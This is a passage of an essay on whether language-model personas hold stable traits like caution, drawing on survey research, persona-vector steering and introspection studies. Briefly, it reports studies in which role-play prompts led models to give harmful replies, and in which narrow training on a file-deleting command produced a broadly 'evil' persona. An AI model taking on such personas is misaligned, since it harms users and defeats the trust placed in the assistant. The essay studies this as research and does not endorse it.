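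Political scientists also looked at whose answers were unstable. If vague questions caused the instability, informed and uninformed voters should be similarly unstable, but comparisons based on general political knowledge gave mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney's *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* used a more specific measure of knowledge, whether people could say which presidential candidate was further to the left on each issue. It averaged each voter's answers to four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. The correlation between the two averages was 0.88 among voters who had placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. Averaging should have removed much of the error due to vague wording in both groups, so Freeder and colleagues conclude that the instability lies mainly in the opinions themselves.

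They add that averaging reduces randomness from any source, so a steady average does not show that an attitude underlies it. A persona's rate of yes answers over 10,000 conversations will likewise hardly differ from its rate over the next 10,000, whatever produces the answers.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject the assumption, which they find in both accounts, that a person normally has one coherent attitude to an issue. They think most people have considerations on both sides and answer from whichever ones come to mind. This explains why earlier questions affect answers so much. In a Cold War survey, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 per cent of those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

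These voters are neither guessing nor misreporting a settled view. If we knew a voter's considerations and the chance that each comes to mind, we would know how likely she is to give each answer, and there might be nothing more to learn about which side she is really on. This is close to the distribution reading of a persona.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* directly tests for a latent variable in models. In one part, the researchers described 500 patients and made 16 requests about each. In three, they asked how likely it was that the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient if the rule is to screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of the disease. Some requests presented an equivalent choice as a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one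 point if not. Others specified how bad it is to miss a sick patient compared with testing a healthy one.

The same belief can produce opposite answers to these requests. A model that puts a patient's chance of having the disease at 15 per cent should recommend screening when the threshold is 5 or 10 per cent, but not when it is 20 or 33 per cent.

The researchers represent the belief by a number z between 0 and 1, which can differ from patient to patient. For each decision j, they assume that

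logit Pr(yes to j) = α(j) + β(j) × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and β(j) is positive. A stronger belief that the patient is ill therefore always makes a yes more likely. The numbers α(j) and β(j) depend on the request but not on the patient. Once z is given, the model treats the 16 answers as independent, so anything that connects a language model's answers about one patient has to pass through that one number. If the language model judged a patient one way when estimating a probability and another way when betting, the predictions would fail.

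To test this, the researchers estimated α and β from one set of patients. For each new patient, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They repeated the experiment with 500 situations from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a secret role, and with 500 comparisons from social science experiments. Their main score, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Of the nine language models, the most capable scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and the weak ones scored much lower. Allowing two latent numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

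Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently, but their willingness to do either rose with z. In the strongest models, this difference largely disappeared. The latent-state reading predicts these results, which would be hard to explain if each request triggered its own unrelated verbal habit.

These results are about beliefs, however, and the prompt contains facts on which to base a belief about a patient. It gives the patient's age, weight and medical history, and a capable model can use these facts whatever the request. A prompt that asks a persona whether it is cautious contains no such facts. Caution should also stay roughly the same from one patient to the next, so it would not appear in z. It might appear in α and β, for example as a reluctance to bet in all three domains. The researchers remark that this reluctance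 could be a form of risk aversion, but they did not set out to measure it.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A further experiment tested whether the belief belongs to the model or to the single conversation. For each of 30 cases in each domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was. The researchers then made five copies of the conversation after each piece and asked each copy for a probability. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. For instance, the probabilities might cluster around 20 per cent after one piece and around 35 per cent after another. The other half was variation among answers that followed the same reasoning.

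A belief that is the same in every conversation cannot explain this clustering. But when the researchers made all 16 requests after each of 20 pieces of reasoning, the answers that followed one piece still helped to predict the answers that followed another about the same case. Answers that followed the same piece generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better. The weights and the case seem to produce a shared leaning, which the reasoning then turns into a more definite belief.

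A persona's account of itself could form in the same way. If it reasons before answering, it may say yes in 68 of 100 conversations because it happened to write out a case for playing safe in those 68. Each conversation would then have a fairly definite state while the reasoning remains in the context, but the character common to all 100 would have only a leaning toward yes.

### Personality questionnaires

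Psychologists also assume a latent variable when they add up someone's answers to a questionnaire. They usually check that the answers are consistent, for example that people who agree with one statement about worrying tend to agree with the others. But people who tick "agree" for every statement will pass this check too. Well-designed questionnaires therefore combine statements like "I worry about things" with ones that a worrier would probably disagree with, such as "I keep my cool".

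We can apply the same check to the persona that says yes 68 per cent of the time when asked whether it would rather play it safe. In other conversations, we ask whether it would rather take a risk. If it says yes to that 32 per cent of the time, the two results fit together. If it says yes 68 per cent of the time again, its leaning is towards "yes" and not towards safety. A formula separates the two. Let F be the average answer to questions where a yes indicates caution, R the average where a yes indicates boldness, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

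trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

With m at 50 per cent, the persona that says yes to risk 32 per cent of the time has a trait score of 68 and no bias. The persona that says yes to both questions 68 per cent of the time has a neutral trait score of 50 and a bias of 18 points.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this formula to 56 models. They gave each model a personality inventory of 300 statements and a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk, all of which large samples of people had also completed. People who agreed more with the statements about worrying agreed less with those about staying calm (a correlation of −0.82). Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. Across the five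 personality traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five models gave the same answer to every statement.

Choice tasks have the same weakness. In a series of lotteries, a model that prefers whatever is labelled B will look like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier option. Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers looked highly consistent on questionnaires and tasks where the same response always indicated more of the trait. When that response indicated less of the trait as often as more, consistency fell to about zero. This happened whether or not the models could see earlier questions, and regardless of the order of the answer options. If "yes" or "B" is always the cautious reply, then a persona's consistently cautious answers are weak evidence that it is cautious.

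Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to remove sampling noise, so the conflicting answers to opposite questions do not come from chance. The bias toward one end of the scale was also fairly steady within each questionnaire. Such answers may well reflect a stable state, but that state is this bias, which has little to do with personality.

A persona may still have a personality, because the percentages describe differences between models. If training had made every assistant almost equally calm, bias would account for most of the differences in their calmness scores, even though each assistant was definitely calm. The statements may also suit models badly, since many presuppose a body or a social life. The ten proprietary models in the study had less bias on average than the open ones, though still more than the average person. Learning about one persona requires asking that persona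 both kinds of question.

### What stays the same when the model answers again

In *Machine individuality* (2026), Kriegmair and Wulff found stable differences between models by looking at their reactions to particular words. They asked ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting a word is or how masculine. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1, which gave about 75 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff then divided every rating into parts:

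rating = overall average + word + model + (model's own view of that word) + noise.

The "word" part is the pattern shared across models' ratings, such as one word being rated more exciting than another. The "model" part is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and the noise is what changes when the same model rates the same word again. On average, the word part explained 32.1 per cent of the variation, and differences in how individual models rated particular words explained 16.9 per cent. The model part and noise made up the remaining 51 per cent. The share due to individual models' ratings of particular words ranged from 4.8 per cent, for how positive a word is, to 34.0 per cent, for how masculine or feminine it is.

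These individual views were also related across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13, and then from those of the other models. The model's own ratings explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variation as the other models' ratings did, depending on the model. Something in each model persists despite the randomness of sampling, and a general preference for high numbers cannot explain it.

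This result may not be about character, because finding the word "engine" masculine is not a trait in the way that caution is. Each scale also had only one set of instructions, so some of the 16.9 per cent may be a reaction to their wording. But the result suggests looking for a persona's character in its specific responses as well as its averages. Two personas might be equally cautious on average but differ consistently in what they are cautious about. A single score would hide this kind of pattern, and Claude Opus 5's different attitudes to whitewater rafting and lotteries in the study by Fish and colleagues could be an example.

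### What a persona says and what it chooses

A persona may describe itself as cautious and then choose the risky option. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the two in four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. In one task, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model also had to name the attribute that had mattered most. Two similar tasks involved public policies and software.

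Freedman and Toni estimated from each model's choices in 400 problems how much weight it gave to each attribute, then used these weights to predict its choices in 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4 per cent of the time. But the attribute that the model named as most important was the most influential, according to the weights, only 61.0 per cent of the time.

Some of these mismatches are minor, because it hardly matters which attribute the model named when two had almost equal influence. The model named the wrong attribute 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the leading attributes were closest, and 11 per cent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. To check the remaining disagreements, Freedman and Toni removed each attribute in turn from the descriptions in 314 cases where the two methods identified different attributes. Removing the attribute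 identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of cases, and removing the one the model named changed it in 36 per cent. The model's choices were therefore a better guide than its explanations to which attributes influenced it.

The 68 yeses in the example are therefore direct evidence of how the persona describes itself, but only indirect evidence of how it chooses. If the two differ, an observer who wants to predict its investments should rely on its choices.

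The choices were not completely steady either. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four versions, with the attributes in different orders and the labels A and B swapped, and sampled each version three times. Any two of the twelve choices for a problem agreed 73 per cent of the time on average, about what an 84 to 16 split on every problem would give. This figure combines differences between versions with differences between repeated samples, so it does not show how much each contributed.

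### Which changes should a trait survive?

Resampling, rewording the question, reordering the options, or changing the earlier conversation can each change a model's answer. Some of these effects are stronger evidence against a trait than others. Reordering the options should not make a cautious persona bold, but a long discussion of mountaineering might reasonably change its answer, as it might a person's. The studies differ in which changes they tried.

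| Study | Same text sampled again | New wording | New order | Different earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* | Yes, after each piece of reasoning | Yes, 16 requests | No | Yes, different reasoning |
| Meyer and colleagues | No | Yes, opposite statements | Yes | Yes, earlier questions shown or hidden |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | Yes, five times | No | No | No |
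| Freedman and Toni | Yes, three times | No | Yes | No |

None of them separates all four kinds of change for a trait such as caution, although the necessary experiment would be simple. Suppose we write 100 versions of the question about playing it safe and ask two personas each version 50 times. Both say yes 68 per cent of the time overall. The first says yes 68 per cent of the time to every version, while the second always says yes to 68 versions and always says no to the other 32. The first persona's answers vary only because of sampling, and the second's only because of wording.

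The persona whose answers depend on the wording may still have one definite degree of caution. The versions might range from "Do you ever prefer to play it safe?" to "Do you always prefer to play it safe?" If it says yes to the 68 mildest and no to the 32 strongest, its answers are as orderly as those of the model that gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease. But if the versions are near-synonyms and the noes are scattered among them, the wording determines the answer. Both cases could produce the same number of yeses, so to distinguish them we would have to rank the versions by strength beforehand and check whether the answers follow the ranking.

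### What a good fit leaves open

If this experiment supported the latent-state reading as strongly as possible, one number, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, would predict how often the persona says yes to any question about risk and how often it chooses the safe option. As with any measured state, whether 0.62 is high enough to count as cautious would still be an open question. The statistical model gives a point at which yes becomes more likely than no, but each question has its own point. The point is lower for "Do you ever prefer to play it safe?" than for "Do you always prefer to play it safe?", and nothing in the model makes any one of these points the boundary of the word "cautious".

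A good fit also would not show that a single state causes the answers. Zaller and Feldman's account of voters shows why. Suppose that a persona has 100 considerations about risk, 68 in favour of safety and 32 against, and draws one at random whenever it has to answer or choose. Another persona has 40 in favour and 60 against. A researcher who compared many such personas would find that a single number for each, its share of considerations in favour of safety, predicted its rate of safe answers to every question. Yet no persona in the group would have a settled attitude that its answers noisily reflected. The number would summarise a distribution, as the distribution reading holds. To show that it reflects something more, researchers would need to find a state inside the model that produces the answers.

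Asking all the questions in one conversation can also produce a misleadingly good fit. Suppose a persona has a 68 per cent chance of answering the first of 20 questions cautiously, and then stays consistent with whichever answer it gave. A researcher who treated each conversation as a separate respondent would find perfect consistency, even if half the questions were reverse-worded, and would infer a latent variable with two values. But that variable would just be the first answer, which the model can reread in the transcript. Copying the conversation before the first answer would reveal this, because some copies would start with a cautious answer and others would not.

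Meyer and colleagues asked each question of the personality inventory in a new conversation, which prevents the model from rereading its earlier answers. But all the conversations start from the same weights and nearly the same text, so any state the persona already has is the same in all of them. If we already know how often the model gives each answer to two questions, its answer to one of them in one conversation cannot help us predict its answer to the other in a different conversation. Correlations appear only when the state varies, which is why the studies compare patients, words or whole models.

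A researcher could test a single persona by giving it, say, ten sets of instructions, each asking for more caution than the last, and checking whether its answers and choices in separate conversations become more cautious together. If they did, the instructions would be acting on something that all the questions measure. The researcher would need a separate test to find out whether the persona has a settled amount of it without instructions.

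## What can the inside of the model settle?

A persona's answers and choices are only indirect evidence of whether it has a settled amount of caution. Someone with access to the weights can look for that amount inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers can read or change any number a language model computes, and rerun it from the same state as often as they like. Nobody can do this with a human brain. But reading the numbers does not show what the model uses them for, so researchers must first work out which pattern, if any, corresponds to caution.

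### How to find and change a trait

Researchers call the thousands of numbers in a token's vector its activations. Many personality traits seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and researchers call such directions persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can find one from a plain-language description of the trait. For caution, the steps would be:

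1. Instruct the model to answer a set of questions as a very cautious character, then to answer the same questions as a very bold one.
2. Choose one layer and average the activations there over all the tokens in the cautious replies. Do the same for the bold replies.
3. Subtract the bold average from the cautious average. The difference is the persona vector.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each vector has only two numbers. If the cautious average is (4, 3) and the bold average is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). To take a reading, we multiply each activation by the matching number in v and add the results. If the persona's activations are (2, 2) when it answers without any special instruction, its reading is

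h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8,

where h stands for the activations. The bold average has a reading of −0.2 and the cautious average a reading of 4.8, so the persona is 60 per cent of the way from bold to cautious.

Steering changes the reading by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. Adding v once turns (2, 2) into (2.6, 2.8) and raises the reading to 3.8. The later layers then use the altered activations. If the direction affects the model's behaviour, adding v should make its replies more cautious, and subtracting v should make them bolder.

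Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight fairly small models and found directions for four states, including one that runs from planning to impulsiveness. They steered each model both ways and had another model judge which of two replies was, for example, more impulsive. The judge was right 63 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the state, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But in two of the eight models, stronger steering did not make the difference in impulsiveness clearer.

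### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged activations for 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, in three open-weight models. Each character answered 240 questions under five instructions. The averaged vectors have thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among them. The main direction runs from fantastical characters to helpful professionals, and the model's ordinary Assistant is close to the professional end.

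A model's position along this axis affects what it does. When prompted to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful replies between 65 and 89 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues then set a minimum position along the axis for two of the models, and moved the activations back up to it whenever they fell below. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

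The reading also changes during a conversation. It stayed near the Assistant end when users wanted help with code, but drifted away when they talked about emotional problems or asked the model about its own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's reading.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors help explain what a persona is. They cite cases in which narrow training changed a model's whole character. One model was trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When researchers asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler, although nothing in the training concerned dinner guests. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the weights already contained what the model needed to play many characters, and that the training moved it along a direction that selects among them. If the model tends to settle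 in certain regions of this space of characters, each region could explain why a set of dispositions occurs together and reappears in different conversations.

On one view, the mechanisms at work in such a region make up a single mind, which is present in every conversation where the region is active. The 100 conversations would then be appearances of one persona. On another view, each conversation has its own mind, which lasts only while the model stays in one region.

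Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had begun describing itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier replies towards the Assistant persona. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the change and a language model every time afterwards. The persona had evidently carried over between turns partly through those activations, so an internal state was helping to produce the model's answers.

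This makes the latent-state reading more plausible, though the state concerned broad character and not caution. Researchers also have to choose carefully which tokens to measure. While Qwen was processing the user's messages, its position on the Assistant Axis seemed to reflect the user's character, so a measurement of "caution" at those tokens might show how cautious the user is.

### Four standards for an internal state

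A direction that separates cautious replies from bold ones might represent something else, such as politeness or length. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the same problem for beliefs, where researchers look for a direction that separates the sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The last column of the table applies these standards to caution, which Herrmann and Levinstein do not discuss.

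| Standard | For a belief | For caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right about facts that the model should know | Readings are high for clearly cautious personas and low for clearly bold ones |
| Coherence | Readings fit together logically and survive rewording | Readings stay the same whether the question is about playing safe or taking risks |
| Uniformity | One method works for cities, numbers and other subjects | One direction works for money, health and whitewater rafting |
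| Use | The model relies on the state in working out what to write | Changing the state changes the persona's choices as well as its self-description |

No single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained programs to tell true sentences from false ones by a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein found that these programs were right over 80 per cent of the time about common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent once the test included sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The programs had picked up something that matched truth only in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because labelling sentences by whether most Westerners believe them can be almost as consistent as labelling them by whether they are true.

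Use is the hardest standard to test, because nobody fully understands how a model gets from its internal states to its output. A liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, so we cannot predict what a model will do with a belief unless we know what else is guiding it. Similarly, a persona might choose the safe investment because it dislikes risk or because it expects the user to approve, and steering would have to distinguish these motives to test for caution.

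Caution is in one respect harder to test than belief. Researchers can check a belief against a known fact, but to check a reading of caution they must already know which personas are cautious. They can know this only in clear cases, and the persona at 68 per cent is not a clear case.

Even so, such tests could support or undermine the latent-state reading. Suppose steering along one direction changed a persona's answers about rafting, lotteries and investments together, and the activation along that direction without steering predicted how often the persona answered cautiously on each subject. This would be much better evidence for a single underlying state than the behavioural results, in which one number summarised many answers. If every subject needed its own direction, there would be no single state for the answers to reflect.

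### Do self-descriptions track internal states?

The 68 yeses might be reports of an internal state, and so evidence about it, or they might be things the model has learned to say about assistants. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compares these two possibilities by giving a model preferences that it could not have learned from ordinary text. The researchers trained the model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave random weights to five attributes, such as noise and price. The training showed which product the character would choose, but not why. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much each attribute mattered.

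Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions of those preferences matched its choices poorly, at 0.25. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences. Two versions of a model can therefore make similar choices while only one describes its choices accurately.

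Atkinson and colleagues also found an internal difference between models that describe themselves accurately and models that don't. They trained 32 pairs, with one model of each kind, and measured which parts of the newly trained material mattered for choosing and which for describing. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. An engineer could make the same comparison for a persona's caution. If its self-descriptions and its choices depended on different parts of the model, the 68 yeses would be weak evidence of how it chooses.

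Martorell and Bianchi's results are less encouraging. They recorded 100 conversations with each of eight models. After every turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate one of four states, such as impulsiveness, from 0 to 9. Asking for the rating moved the internal reading by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Even where ratings and readings were clearly related, the reading before the question explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for the reading after it. Steering the internal states changed most ratings in the expected direction, so the states had some influence. But a rating was usually related at least as strongly to one of the other three states as to the one it was supposed to measure. Larger models did no better, although the largest had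 only 27 billion parameters.

In the example of the 100 conversations, no reply comes before the question, so the answer may reflect a state that the question produced. That state could still reflect a stable disposition, just as a person's reluctance to jump may appear only when someone suggests jumping.

A more direct test is to change a model's activations and see whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, and on some trials added the vector for a concept to their activations. The models sometimes detected the change and gave few false alarms. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the test with open-weight models and added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. These trials left the activations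 unchanged, but two models that had done well in the original test often reported an injected thought. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

Training can improve self-reports. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues that models report their internal states badly because normal training gives them no feedback about those states. He trained models with this feedback on questions such as what probability they had assigned to a word, or which of their specialised sub-networks had processed it. The models learned to answer most kinds of question, but did not learn to report what share of the work the leading sub-network had received. A persona with similar training might correctly report that it had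 a 68 per cent chance of saying yes, which would be a description of its answer distribution.

### Why prediction stops at 68 per cent

Even perfect instruments could not predict the persona's individual answers very well. If it answers in one word, all 100 conversations have the same weights and the same text until the program draws that word. Apart from rounding errors, any measurement before the draw gives the same result in every conversation, so it cannot help an observer tell the future yeses from the future noes. If she predicts "yes" with probability q, her chance of being right is

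0.68q + 0.32(1 − q) = 0.32 + 0.36q.

This is highest when q is 1, so her best strategy is to predict "yes" every time, and in the long run she will be right 68 per cent of the time. She could do better if she knew the seed, but the seed belongs to the sampling program and has nothing to do with the persona's character.

When the persona reasons before it answers, the limit on how accurately a reading of the model's internals can predict the answer depends on when the reading is taken. Suppose that in 70 per cent of conversations the persona writes out a case for safety and then says yes with 95 per cent probability. In the other 30 per cent it writes out a case for risk and then says yes with 5 per cent probability. The overall rate is still 68 per cent, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. A reading taken after the reasoning could predict the answer correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared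 with at most 68 per cent for one taken before it.

If researchers report that an internal reading predicts a persona's answers with 95 per cent accuracy, we need to know when they took the reading. A late reading may only show which side the reasoning supported, which anyone could learn from the text.

The latent-state reading is compatible with this limit, because a state could determine how often the persona says yes without determining any particular answer. But if someone claims that the persona is really cautious and that the 32 noes are errors, no measurement taken in advance could show which conversations would contain those errors.

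### Where on the scale does caution begin?

The midpoint between the bold and cautious averages depends on the instructions the researchers chose. In the two-number example, the midpoint is 2.3 and the persona's reading is 2.8, so we might classify the persona as cautious. Suppose a more extreme cautious instruction had produced an average of (7, 7) instead of (4, 3). The direction v and the persona's reading would stay the same, but the midpoint would rise to 4.8, which would put the persona on the bold side.

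Lu and colleagues also had to choose a cut-off, for their minimum reading on the Assistant Axis. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a large collection of readings and chose the 25th because it best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving ability. This was a sensible engineering decision, but it did not show where a model stops being the Assistant.

Epistemicists and supervaluationists can agree about every number in the model and every effect of steering, so no measurement of the persona at 2.8 favours either side.

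### Could a jump or a gap supply a boundary?

Both sides might accept a boundary found inside the model. If a small change in some internal quantity made a persona switch abruptly from bold to cautious, the switch would be a natural place to draw the line. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found something that looks like this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a character, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions, then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in character. The probability changed slowly at first, then quickly around 50 per cent, and levelled off.

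Their explanation uses the log-odds of an answer in character, which is another name for the logit in the kidney disease study. In outline,

log-odds = a + b × (steering strength) + c × N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples and a, b, c and α are constants that they estimate from the data. The log-odds change smoothly as N grows, but equal changes in them have unequal effects on the probability. Raising the log-odds from −4 to −2 raises the probability only from 2 to 12 per cent, whereas raising them from −2 to 0 takes it from 12 to 50 per cent. Predictions from this model had a correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities that Bigelow and colleagues measured. The behaviour therefore changes suddenly although the quantity behind it does not. Steering also moves the change to a different number of examples.

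Even if we drew the boundary at 50 per cent, where the curve is steepest, we would still have to decide which version of the question defines the word. For one-word answers, 50 per cent is less arbitrary than 65 because it is the only rate between 0 and 100 that stays the same at every temperature. But the curve for any yes-or-no question is steepest at 50 per cent, and milder and stronger versions of a question reach that rate at different levels of caution.

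Models can also change abruptly during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned directions for misaligned behaviour within a narrow range of training steps. If models learned caution as abruptly, few might finish training halfway through the change, and their readings could form two separate groups.

The best evidence for separate groups concerns whole characters. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the space of personas contains regions that a model tends to enter and then stay in. For example, training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports moved models in very similar directions, towards the same "evil" persona, and once a conversation has brought that persona out, the model is hard to steer back. Beckmann and Butlin regard this evidence as partial, and the regions may not have clear edges, since models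 in Lu and colleagues' conversations drifted away from the Assistant gradually. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that a model's activations formed clusters by question topic, but some clusters overlapped, which the paper takes as a sign of a continuous space. Its statistical method also finds the directions that best separate groups the researchers have already labelled, which tends to make clusters look distinct.

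The Assistant and an evil persona could both be cautious, so a boundary between them would not separate cautious personas from bold ones. A persona that answers yes 68 per cent of the time may be well inside the Assistant's region. None of these experiments measured caution in many personas to see whether the readings fell into two groups.

Suppose someone did this and found no persona with a reading between 1 and 4. Both sides could then classify every existing persona. But an engineer could take a persona from the lower group and steer it to 2.5. If the later layers always pushed such a persona into one group or the other, the model would have a natural boundary. But the smooth changes that Bigelow and colleagues found suggest that the persona would stay in between, at least for the characters they tested. It would then be a new borderline case, and the two sides would disagree about it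 as before.
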